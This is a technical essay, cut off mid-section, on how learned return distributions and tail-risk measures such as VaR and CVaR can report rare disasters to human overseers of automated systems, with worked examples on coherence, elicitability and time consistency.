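# Using Learned Return Distributions to Communicate Tail Risk to Human Overseers

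## What a return distribution is and what an overseer would want from it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring the results of its actions with a number, called a reward. Over many attempts, the system learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. Most such systems predict only the average total reward that will follow an action. Distributional reinforcement learning methods predict all the possible totals and the probability of each. These predictions include rare disasters as well as ordinary results, so they may help an overseer, a person who can approve an automated system, stop it or take over from it.

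Researchers had studied the distribution of total reward since the 1970s, but distributional methods became prominent after Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) used them in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* to beat the best earlier scores on several Atari video games. Later researchers presented the learned distributions as an aid to interpretation. For example, Théate and Ernst (2022) argued in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a person can understand a system's decision better by looking at the distributions behind it.

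### From rewards to a return distribution

The state is the situation the system faces: for a self-driving car, its position, its speed and whatever its sensors have picked up about the road. An action is one of the choices open to it there, such as braking. A policy is the rule that picks the action, and it may pick at random, with fixed probabilities. After each action the environment supplies a reward and a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

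$$Z = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

The same action in the same state can lead to different returns, because the reward, the next state and the policy's choices may all vary. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return for a particular state and action, given that the system follows a fixed policy afterwards.

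Suppose policy A returns 10 every time, while policy B returns 11 with probability 0.99 and −89 with probability 0.01. Both have a mean return of 10, since 0.99 × 11 + 0.01 × (−89) = 10. A system that learns only mean returns cannot distinguish them, but the person responsible for the consequences would presumably want to know which one is running.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

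The worst outcomes of a distribution form its tail, and finance has two standard numbers for describing it. Both need a tail level $\alpha$, the fraction of outcomes that counts as "worst". Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of that fraction:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

In words: start at the worst return and move upwards until the returns passed so far have a combined probability of at least $\alpha$. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within the worst fraction, which amounts to averaging VaR over all levels up to $\alpha$:

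$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

The worst 5% of Policy B's return distribution consists of a return of −89 with probability 0.01 and a return of 11 with probability 0.04. Its CVaR at the 5% level is (0.01 × (−89) + 0.04 × 11) / 0.05 = −9.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of a return below zero | 0% | 1% |
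| 5% VaR | 10 | 11 |
| 5% CVaR | 10 | −9 |
| 1% CVaR | 10 | −89 |

By VaR, Policy B looks slightly better than Policy A. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, criticise VaR on this ground among others: it takes no account of how severe a loss is. If the −89 became −8,900, B's 5% VaR would still be 11. (Expected shortfall is the banking name for CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche also reverse the sign, so that B's figure would appear as a loss of 9.)

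Many papers, including Théate and Ernst's, define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. This definition gives the same answer as the formula above for a smooth distribution, but not for Policy B. B's 5% VaR is 11 and every possible return is at or below 11, so the mean is taken over the whole distribution and comes out as 10. An overseer reading that figure would conclude that B carries no more risk than A. The formula above, which Acerbi and Tasche show to be equivalent to the original definition of CVaR, includes only enough of the probability at 11 to make up the worst 5%.

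### What an overseer could do with the report

An overseer can use a return distribution to decide whether to approve a policy before it is deployed. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that penalise variance to different degrees, for a spacecraft that inspects several objects in orbit. Moving from a light penalty to a heavier one lowers the mean return from 7.84 to 6.66, but it raises the lower decile (the 10% VaR) from 0.02 to 2.42 and cuts the probability of a loss from 10.0% to 7.5%. An overseer choosing between the two policies can see how much mean return they would give up for the extra safety.

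An overseer could also use return distributions to choose between actions. Bellemare and colleagues show the learned distributions at one moment in the game Space Invaders, when three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The distributions for those three actions put significant probability on zero, the return that follows a lost game. The mean would have averaged losing and surviving into a number that matches neither outcome. Théate and Ernst score each action by a weighted average of its mean and a tail measure. With equal weights and the 5% CVaR as the tail measure, Policy A scores 10 and Policy B scores 0.5.

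Taking over is harder to support, because a return distribution assumes that the system's own policy continues and gives no estimate of what will happen if a human takes control. Safety drivers already take over from self-driving cars, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a California rule that requires companies to report how many miles they drive per takeover or shutdown of the autonomous mode. A bad tail is no reason to take over if the human's tail is worse, so the overseer has to estimate how the human would do.

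Finally, the report could trigger an alarm. Théate and Ernst give a suitable rule, though they intend it for training: the probability of a return at or below some minimum must not exceed a chosen threshold. If the minimum is zero, Policy B would set off an alarm with a 0.5% threshold but not one with a 5% threshold.

Researchers already use learned distributions in several of these ways. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, lists work that plots them to interpret a system's behaviour, applies CVaR to them to make policies more cautious, or monitors them as safety signals. *GAINS* (2026), for instance, plots them for a box-pushing robot that people can interrupt. Early in training, pushing a box towards its goal could succeed but often ended in a human intervention or a safety violation, so the distribution was wide. Later its lower-tail values rose above 6. Researchers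 read those plots while studying their own system without time pressure, which is much easier than reading them as an operator with a few seconds to decide.

### Outcome randomness and model uncertainty

A person can be unsure about a result for two reasons. One is outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the system is fully known, as with the roll of a fair die. The other is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or an imperfect model. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces the outcome randomness in reinforcement learning to randomness in the rewards, state transitions and policy.

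A return distribution is meant to express only the randomness of outcomes, because its definition takes the environment and the policy as given, leaving only chance to vary. Bellemare and colleagues state explicitly that the distribution describes randomness in the system's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about that environment.

Policy B illustrates the difference. If its developers run it 100 times, the chance that they never see the −89 return is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In that case every run returns 11, and a model that fits the data perfectly will predict 11 with certainty. The predicted spread is then zero, even though the developers should worry about outcomes they have not seen. After 300 runs, the chance that they have never seen the −89 is still about 5%.

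One way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this with a set of predicted return distributions, which it averages quantile by quantile. Model uncertainty is the mean squared distance of the individual predictions from that average, and outcome randomness is the mean variance within them. Suppose one model has learned Policy B correctly and another predicts a return of 11 with certainty. The average distribution then has −39 in its worst 1% and 11 elsewhere, so model uncertainty is 0.01 × 50² = 25 and outcome randomness is (99 + 0) / 2 = 49.5. An overseer who saw both figures would at least know that the models disagree about something. But if −89 never came up in any model's training, all of them may predict 11, and the method would show no disagreement.

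In practice, the learned spread is not a clean measure of outcome randomness either. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) says that the variance of a learned distribution converges to a reasonable proxy for outcome randomness, but Prasad, drawing on earlier work, notes that the spread mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The early Atari results fit Prasad's view better. The games ran on a deterministic emulator, yet Bellemare and colleagues found that the learned distributions were often close to bell curves, which they attributed to a side effect of their own approximation.

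### Four conditions for a useful report

A report on tail risk is worth an overseer's attention only if the reward measures the harm that matters, the estimated tail is accurate, the displayed summary fits the decision, and the overseer reads it correctly and can act on it.

Accuracy is the condition researchers can test most directly, by comparing predictions with simulated outcomes. Prasad restarted simple video games from saved moments, ran each of the two leading actions 2,000 times, and looked at the cases where the learned distributions implied that the two actions differed most in risk. Across three algorithms, the simulations refuted between 40% and 95% of those differences, so reading risk directly from the distributions would often have been misleading in these cases.

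Even a perfectly accurate distribution can mislead an overseer if the summary is poorly chosen. In their experiments, Théate and Ernst gave equal weight to the mean and the 10% VaR. That works in their test worlds. In one, for example, the risky goal gives a reward of −1 a quarter of the time, which is often enough for the 10% VaR to reflect it. But for the two policies here, the same score is 10 for A and 10.5 for B, so it favors the policy that can end in disaster. CVaR avoids this particular mistake, but whoever sets the tail level largely decides how alarming the policy looks. B's CVaR is −89 at 1%, −39 at 2%, −9 at 5% and +1 at 10%.

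The figure of −9 is easy to misread because Policy B never produces that return. A hurried overseer could take it for the worst case, which is ten times as bad, or for a loss that happens 5% of the time, when the disaster happens 1% of the time. Even a correct reading is of little use to an overseer who can't intervene or who gets the warning too late to act.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

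Better prediction cannot make up for a failure of the condition on the reward. Suppose Policy A earns its steady 10 by a route that injures a bystander one time in a hundred, and the reward has no term for bystanders. The return distribution is a single spike at 10, and its CVaR is 10 at every level. The prediction is already correct, so more data or a better algorithm would not reveal the injuries. Knox and colleagues point out that leaving an outcome out of the reward amounts to indifference towards it. In their milder example, a driving reward that counts progress and ignores the passengers can favour violent acceleration.

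In the small test worlds of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the system learns from a visible reward, but the experimenters evaluate it on a hidden performance function that also covers safety. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same split and defines a safety gap as the expected visible return minus the expected hidden return. If an action does lasting damage that lowers the hidden score but not the visible reward, a return distribution learned from the visible reward would not reflect that damage. The experimenters can look up the hidden score, but an overseer of a working system usually cannot, because anyone who had written such a score down would probably have used it as the reward.

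Published rewards for serious tasks have the same problem, and in driving it extends to harms that the designers did include. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on self-driving cars, and for nine of them could work out how the reward ranks a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination against a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards rank the crash higher. The other two rank it lower but still penalize crashes too little. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving scores higher on average than staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Because the seven rewards give the crash a higher return than parking, an overseer who searched the lower tail for collisions would be looking in the wrong place. Checking for this takes only a little arithmetic, and it makes sense to do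 it before anyone reads a tail estimate.

A reward can also count a harm but cap its size. If the designers of Policy B cap every loss at −10, the −89 becomes −10, B's mean rises to 10.79 and its 5% CVaR rises from −9 to 6.8. B's mean is now higher than A's, and a catastrophe a hundred times larger would produce the same figures. The learning algorithm can have this effect even when the reward has no cap. Bellemare and colleagues limited predicted returns to between −10 and 10, and they note that such a range treats all returns beyond its ends as equivalent. Discounting similarly reduces the weight of delayed harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 100 that arrives 500 steps later lowers the return by less than 1. Nearly all the driving papers discount future reward, although Knox and colleagues say that the undiscounted sum is generally the correct measure for tasks with a natural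 end.

The remedy is to measure harm outside the reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) does this for language models whose reward comes from an automated safety judge. Two other judges also score the outputs during training, but their scores never enter the reward. The paper tracks the share of all responses to harmful prompts that an outside judge marks as harmful but the reward judge confidently lets through. A significant rise in that share means that training is producing more harm that the reward judge misses, which a return distribution could not show. The paper makes the comparison under four definitions of harm (each outside judge alone, both together, or either one), a sensible precaution because the outside judges can also miss harm.

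## Theory: choosing a number to describe the tail

Even if the reward measures the harm that matters, an overseer cannot study a whole distribution before every decision, so someone has to choose a number that summarises its tail. Financial mathematicians have argued over that choice since the 1990s. They were writing about banks, but most of their results also apply to a person who supervises several automated systems.

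They count losses as positive, which makes the argument easier to follow. Let $L = -Z$ be the loss, and let $\rho(L)$ be the figure the overseer receives, where a larger figure means more risk. For CVaR, $\rho_\alpha(L) = -\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$, so a CVaR of −80 becomes a CVaR loss of 80.

### Four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any sensible measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, restate them for the costs that a robot runs up:

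| Axiom | Statement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $L \le L'$ in every circumstance, then $\rho(L) \le \rho(L')$ |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(L + c) = \rho(L) + c$ for any fixed amount $c$ |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(bL) = b\,\rho(L)$ for any $b \ge 0$ |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(L + L') \le \rho(L) + \rho(L')$ |

Monotonicity means that a system which never loses more than another in any outcome must not get the higher risk figure. The mean cost plus a multiple of the variance, a very popular measure in robotics, breaks this rule. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers across four equally likely disturbances. The better controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the worse one has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. Mean plus variance comes to 3.75 for the better controller and 3.44 for the worse one, because the worse one's costs vary less. An overseer who went by that figure would pick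 the worse controller, even though its cost is never lower. Any policy that trades mean return against variance, like those for the spacecraft in the previous section, is open to the same mistake.

Translation invariance and positive homogeneity keep the figure in the same units as the loss. If every system pays an extra 5 for fuel, every figure rises by 5. If the accounts switch from dollars to cents, every figure grows a hundredfold and the ranking stays the same. Majumdar and Pavone interpret $\rho$ as the deposit that an imagined Robot Certification Agency would demand before a robot may operate. This assumes that losses are measured in money, which rewards in reinforcement learning seldom are. When a reward mixes passenger comfort with collisions, an overseer can compare two figures but can't tell how much harm "80" represents.

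Subadditivity, the pooling axiom, matters most to an overseer who watches several systems. Each learned return distribution describes only one system and contains no information about whether it fails at the same time as the others. The fleet's exact risk depends on that information, but if the measure is subadditive, the overseer can add up the separate figures to get an upper bound.

### Two systems that look safe apart

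VaR offers no such guarantee. Suppose two independent systems each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. Because 4% is less than 5%, the 5% VaR of each system (banks would call it the 95% VaR) is zero. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the pair is a loss of 100, whereas an overseer who added the two separate figures would have expected zero.

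The 5% CVaR loss of one system is (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, both systems fail with probability 0.16% and exactly one fails with probability 7.68%. The worst 5% of outcomes therefore consists of the 0.16% in which the pair loses 200 and another 4.84% in which it loses 100. The average loss over that 5% is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2, which is less than 160, the sum of the two systems' separate CVaR losses.

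Now suppose the two systems share a software fault, so they always fail together. Each system's return distribution is unchanged, but the pair now loses 200 with probability 4%. The table gives several measures for both versions of the pair.

| Figure, as a loss | One system | Sum of two | Independent pair | Pair that fails together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5% VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
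| Mean of losses at or beyond the 5% VaR | 4 | 8 | 102.0 | 8 |
| 5% CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 | 160 |
| Half mean, half 5% CVaR | 42 | 84 | 55.6 | 84 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.05 | 38.6 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 135.6 |
| Worst case | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

VaR makes the pair with the shared fault look safer than the independent pair, when it is actually riskier. The error grows with the number of systems. Ten independent systems have a 33.5% probability of at least one failure, and their joint VaR is a loss of 200. If all ten share the fault, they lose 1,000 with probability 4%, and their VaR is zero. The CVaR is a loss of about 213 for the independent systems and about 800 for those with the shared fault.

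The third row of the table uses Théate and Ernst's definition of CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, show that this version is not coherent when single outcomes have positive probability. In this example, two systems with a figure of 4 each have a combined figure of 102 when they run side by side, far above their sum of 8. For normally distributed losses, even VaR avoids this problem, and Rockafellar and Uryasev note that minimising VaR, CVaR or variance then leads to the same choice. But a failure with a probability just under the tail level is not unusual for a safety overseer.

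### Two other ways to write CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev published a second formula for CVaR in 2000, for smooth distributions, and their 2002 paper extends it to all others:

$$\rho_\alpha(L) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - c,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

The number $c$ can be seen as money set aside in advance, and $1/\alpha$ as a penalty rate on any loss the reserve doesn't cover. At the 5% level, the penalty rate is 20. For one of the systems above, a reserve of 100 has an expected cost of 100, a reserve of 50 costs 50 + 20 × 0.04 × 50 = 90, and no reserve costs 20 × 0.04 × 100 = 80. The lowest cost, 80, is the CVaR loss, and the reserve that achieves it, zero, is the VaR. For the independent pair, the best reserve is 100, at a cost of 100 + 20 × 0.0016 × 100 = 103.2.

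The formula made CVaR practical because a computer can search for the best decision and the best reserve in a single optimisation. It also explains why CVaR is steadier than VaR. CVaR is the lowest cost, which changes gradually as the inputs change, whereas VaR is the reserve that achieves it, which can jump. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR varies continuously with the tail level, while VaR may not. Errors in an estimated probability have a similar effect. If a learned distribution puts one system's failure probability at 5.1% instead of 4.9%, the system's 5% VaR jumps from zero to a loss of 100, while its CVaR loss moves only from 98 to 100.

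CVaR also has a dual form, as a worst case over altered probabilities. With outcomes $i$ that have probabilities $p_i$ and losses $L_i$,

$$\rho_\alpha(L) = \max_q \sum_i q_i L_i \quad \text{where} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

Suppose an opponent who wants to raise the mean loss may reassign the probabilities, but may not multiply any of them by more than $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level. The opponent can raise one system's failure probability from 4% to 80%, which makes the mean loss 80. For the independent pair, the opponent can raise the probability of a double failure from 0.16% to 3.2% and assign the remaining 96.8% to single failures, which makes the mean loss 103.2 again.

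According to Majumdar and Pavone, every coherent measure has this form, and the measures differ only in which probability distributions the opponent may choose from. Subadditivity follows because the opponent must pick one distribution for both systems when they are assessed together, but can pick the most damaging one for each when they are assessed separately. The separate figures therefore add up to at least as much as the figure for the pair.

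Majumdar and Pavone also point out that a coherent measure therefore protects against errors in the probabilities themselves. This protection is limited. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100, and a model puts its probability at 0.2% when the truth is 4%. The 5% CVaR loss computed from the model is 0.002 × 100 / 0.05 = 4, which equals the true *mean* loss, but the true CVaR loss is 80. So the reported figure covers the average result under a twentyfold error but badly understates the tail. It also doesn't protect against outcomes to which the model wrongly assigns zero probability, since twenty times zero is zero.

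### Blending tail levels, and the entropic measure

A CVaR rests on a single tail level. Spectral measures average it over many:

$$\rho(L) = \int_0^1 \rho_\alpha(L)\, \nu(d\alpha)$$

Here $\nu$ is a set of weights that add up to one. CVaR at the 100% level is the mean, so "half mean, half 5% CVaR" is a spectral measure and is coherent. Théate and Ernst's action score has the same form when its tail measure is CVaR computed by the full definition. The score is not coherent when its tail measure is the 5% VaR, because it then gives a loss of 2 for each system but 54 for the independent pair.

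Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms to the original four and arrive at spectral measures, which they recommend for robots. Comonotone additivity means that combining losses that rise and fall together does not reduce the total risk, which is why the CVaR loss of the pair with the shared fault is exactly 160. Law invariance means that the figure depends only on how likely each loss is, not on the circumstances that produce it. Any figure computed from a return distribution has this property, because the distribution contains only the possible returns and their probabilities. An overseer who adds a delivery robot to a fleet would like to know whether it breaks down in the same storms as the others, but cannot work that out from its return distribution, whichever measure they choose.

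Someone still has to set the weights, and a blended figure is harder to explain than a CVaR at a stated level. Showing the overseer the CVaR at three or four levels would probably be more useful. The steep change between Policy B's figures at 1% and 10% (−89 and +1) is informative, and a blend would hide it.

The entropic measure, which is popular in control engineering, works differently:

$$\rho_\theta(L) = \frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta L}\big]$$

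The exponential makes large losses count for much more than small ones, and $\theta$ sets how much more. The measure satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but neither homogeneity nor subadditivity. With $\theta = 0.05$, one system scores 38.6. A system with the same failure probability and twice the loss scores 135.6, whereas homogeneity would require exactly double, or 77.2. Two systems that always fail together are equivalent to one system with doubled losses, so the pair with the shared fault also scores 135.6, whereas subadditivity would require at most the sum of the separate scores, again 77.2.

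Counting risk that way can be reasonable, because losing both backup generators at once is usually worse than losing one of them on two separate occasions. The entropic figure reflects this and CVaR does not. But the overseer can no longer add up the separate figures to get an upper limit for the fleet. The parameter $\theta$ also depends on the units of the loss, so anyone who switches from dollars to cents has to divide $\theta$ by 100, or the rankings may change.

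### The case for coherence in robotics, and the objections

Majumdar and Pavone start from two measures that robotics researchers already use, the mean and the worst case. They say a passenger would not be reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average, and a car that must never crash would never drive. Designers need a measure between the two, and without axioms to guide them they may choose a bad one. In one of their examples, a robot that minimises the 30% VaR accepts a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion in order to reduce the cost of another outcome by 0.01. They expect that regulators may one day prescribe approved risk measures for robots.

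The argument is convincing for monotonicity, and for homogeneity as long as homogeneity concerns only units. But a loss ten times as large may be more than ten times as bad, since it could bankrupt the operator. A defender of homogeneity can fairly reply that the loss itself should include this extra harm, but then whoever writes the reward has to account for it.

Majumdar and Pavone have their own doubts about subadditivity. They describe a humanoid robot with one cost for leaning its torso and another for looking away from its target. The robot cannot perform the posture and gaze tasks separately, so it is unclear what the risk of each one alone would mean. They suggest that the pooling axioms may suit high-level decisions but not low-level control. Most decisions that reach a human overseer are presumably high-level.

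Rau-Bredow (2019) raises a more fundamental objection in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, arguing that bank mergers can create extra risk, contrary to the axiom, and showing that they can increase deposit insurers' payouts. Connecting machines can create extra risk too. Suppose someone connects the two independent systems so that a failure of either brings down both. The connected pair loses 200 with probability 7.84%, so its 5% CVaR loss is 200, more than the 160 the overseer got by adding.

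This result is consistent with subadditivity, which concerns the sum of two given losses, because connecting the systems changed the losses. But an overseer who adds up the separate CVaR figures gets a safe upper limit only if the systems behave together as they do alone, and robots that share a road or a power supply may not.

### When the only outcomes are success and failure

In many tasks nothing matters except whether the system succeeds. Let failure give a return of −1, with probability $p$, and let success give 0. If $p$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains every failure and is topped up with successes, so its average return is $-p/\alpha$. If $p$ is at least $\alpha$, the worst fraction contains only failures and averages −1. Together:

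$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = -\min\left(\frac{p}{\alpha},\, 1\right)$$

Here, the failure probability $p$ is a better number to report than the CVaR. Because $p$ determines the whole distribution, an overseer who knows it learns nothing more from the CVaR or the distribution. An overseer given only the CVaR may learn less, since systems that fail 6% and 60% of the time both have a 5% CVaR of −1. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% CVaR of −0.2, which a hurried reader could mistake for a 20% chance of failure.

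Discounting gives the return distribution many possible values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure after 10 steps gives a return of −0.90 and a failure after 100 steps gives −0.37. Beyond $p$, the distribution then only adds information about when failures happen, and the overseer might prefer to see the times.

A related result covers failures of differing severity, provided they are rare. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, consider a system with a highest possible return $x^*$ that it reaches on most runs. If the probability of anything lower is below $\alpha$, then

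$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

The reason is the same as in the binary case. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs contains all the imperfect ones, and the remaining $1-\alpha$ all return $x^*$. The overall mean is the weighted average of the means of these two parts, and solving for the mean of the worst part gives the formula. Policy B, with a mean of 10 and a highest return of 11, has a 5% CVaR of (10 − 0.95 × 11) / 0.05 = −9, as before.

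So a system that learns only the mean can also supply the CVaR, as long as someone knows the highest return and knows that failures are rare enough. When they are, CVaR and the mean give the same ranking among systems with the same highest return. (This doesn't apply to Policies A and B, whose highest returns are 10 and 11.) CVaR also fails to separate how often failures happen from how bad they are. Suppose a variant of Policy B returns −39 with probability 2% and 11 otherwise. Its mean is 10 and its 5% CVaR is −9, both identical to Policy B's, although its worst outcome is less than half as bad. At the 1% level, the CVaR is −39 for the variant and −89 for Policy B. To learn about severity, an overseer needs a tail level no higher than the probability of failure, which is also where data are scarcest.

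This situation comes up in practice. Bourigault and colleagues use the result to decide when a test budget must be planned around the tail and when the mean is enough. They measured the difference between the two plans, on a scale from 0 to 1, for language models that review their own answers. The median difference was zero on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on which failures were more frequent, the median ranged from 0.08 to 0.33.

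### Checking a reported figure against outcomes

An overseer who receives risk figures for months will want to know how good they were, and perhaps which of two prediction methods to keep. The usual approach is to score each forecast against the outcome and compare the average scores, but the score has to suit the quantity being forecast. Gneiting (2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process and always gave the true mean, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. Of the four scores Gneiting tried, the statistician came first only on squared error.

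Squared error is a suitable score for the mean because forecasting the true mean gives the lowest expected squared error. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if there is a score whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the quantity's true value. VaR is elicitable, and Ziegel's *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) describes it as perhaps the most prominent example in risk management. For the 5% VaR, one suitable score gives a penalty of 0.95 for each unit the return falls below the forecast and 0.05 for each unit it rises above the forecast.

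Gneiting proved that CVaR is not elicitable, and the systems from earlier show why. One loses 100 with probability 4% and another always loses 80, so both have a 5% CVaR loss of 80. Under a suitable score, the forecast "80" would therefore need to have the best expected score for each system. If a coin toss decides which system runs, the expected score of any forecast is the average of its expected scores for the two systems, so "80" still comes out best. But "80" is the wrong forecast for the mixture, which loses 100 with probability 2% and 80 with probability 50%, and so has a CVaR loss of (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 80) / 0.05 = 88.

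Kou and Peng point out in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) that if a quantity is not elicitable, nobody can tell which of several competing forecasts of it is best by comparing their errors, whatever score they use. Some readers took this as a reason to abandon CVaR. Fissler and Ziegel largely removed the difficulty in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) by proving that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula suggests why. When the reserve $c$ equals the VaR, the CVaR loss is the mean of $c + \max(L - c, 0)/\alpha$, and means are easy to score. A forecaster who also reports the VaR provides the value of $c$ needed to score the CVaR this way.

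It helps overseers to have at least the VaR recorded next to every CVaR. With a distributional system, the operator can do better by storing the whole predicted distribution. Gneiting recommends forecasting the full distribution where possible, and there are scores that favour the true distribution over any other.

Outcomes can still be used to check a CVaR, despite the negative result. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche explain in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods. Someone who can restart a simulator from the same state thousands of times, as Prasad did, can compute the CVaR of the simulated returns and compare it with the prediction. Regulators can likewise test a bank's own figures without ranking them against a rival's. Scores become important when each state occurs only once, as in most real operation. In the rare-failure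 case above, where the highest return is known, CVaR is a rescaled mean, so it can be scored with squared error.

Scoring cannot correct for disasters that have not yet occurred. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives Policy B's 5% VaR and CVaR as 11 and −9, while a second, who doesn't know that a return of −89 is possible, gives 11 and 11. Until the −89 occurs, the record is identical to that of a policy that always returns 11, so any valid score for the VaR and CVaR pair will rank the second forecaster first.

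## Theory: how risk changes while a task unfolds

A CVaR figure describes future risk from a single moment. An overseer watching a system work will usually see the figure again as the task goes on. The later figure may measure something quite different, even though it has the same name and tail level.

### The same figure at two moments

Suppose a delivery robot has a 90% chance of finding a clear road, for a return of 10, and a 10% chance of finding the road blocked. In that case, the robot tries to squeeze past the obstacle, which works nine times in ten, for a return of 0, and otherwise ends in a crash, for a return of −100. There are no rewards before the robot reaches the obstacle, and no discounting.

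At the start, the worst 10% of runs are the ones with a blocked road. Their average return is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10, so the display shows a 10% CVaR of −10. When the robot arrives at a blocked road, the display recalculates the 10% CVaR from there. The crash now makes up the worst 10% of possible outcomes, so the figure drops to −100.

The crash had a probability of 1% when the run began. The second figure covers only that 1%, whereas the first covered every run on a blocked road. To keep measuring the same outcomes, the display would have to switch to the mean return on a blocked road, which is still −10. The right tail level depends on how likely the branch was. If 40% of roads were blocked, the worst 10% of runs would be the worst quarter of runs on blocked roads, so the display would have to switch to the 25% CVaR.

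Now let the robot turn back at the obstacle instead, for a certain return of −20.

| Figure | Squeeze past | Turn back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% CVaR at the start | −10 | −20 |
| 10% CVaR at the obstacle | −100 | −20 |
| Mean at the obstacle | −10 | −20 |

An overseer who uses the 10% CVaR to choose a plan would decide at the start to squeeze past the obstacle, but would turn back after applying the same measure on reaching it. CVaR is therefore not time-consistent, meaning that a plan that is best by CVaR at the start may not remain best by it at every later moment.

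Either choice is reasonable. A company with thousands of robots might stick to the plan, while a pedestrian standing beside the obstacle would care only about the crash. But the drop from −10 to −100 does not mean that something unforeseen has happened.

Some safety methods reapply the same tail level at every step. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) limits the CVaR of a safety cost, which is separate from the reward, and defines a policy as safe if it respects the limit from every step onwards. If the limit were 50, the plan to squeeze past would meet it at the start but exceed it at the obstacle. Turning back would meet it at every step, but would worsen the 10% CVaR at the start from −10 to −20. The limit also covers only future costs, so a run that has already accumulated a safety cost of 40 has the same limit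 as a new one.

### Exponential utility, which avoids the problem

Risk-sensitive control is much older than distributional reinforcement learning. In 1972 Howard and Matheson replaced the mean return with an exponential utility, which is the entropic measure of the previous section applied to returns. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give the equation that results. For a risk-averse system with sensitivity $\theta$ and no discounting, it amounts to

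$$V_t(x) = \max_a \left\{ -\frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\theta\,(R + V_{t+1}(X'))}\right] \right\}$$

Here $V_t(x)$ is the value of state $x$ at step $t$, $R$ is the next reward and $X'$ is the next state. A Bellman equation links the value of a state to the values of the states after it. Dynamic programming can solve it by starting at the final step and working backwards.

This works because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards already earned multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor, so they can't change which option is best. With $\theta = 0.01$, squeezing past has an entropic loss of 15.9 and turning back has one of 20, so the robot squeezes past. With $\theta = 0.05$, the losses are 55.1 and 20, so it turns back. In both cases, the robot makes the same choice whether it decides at the start or at the obstacle.

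But few overseers could say what a $\theta$ of 0.01 means, whereas "the average of the worst 10% of runs" needs little explanation. This is probably one reason so much later work has tried to make CVaR usable over many steps.

### Static and nested risk

Static CVaR treats the whole return as one quantity and measures its tail once. Nested CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, measures risk again at every step. For a task with two rewards:

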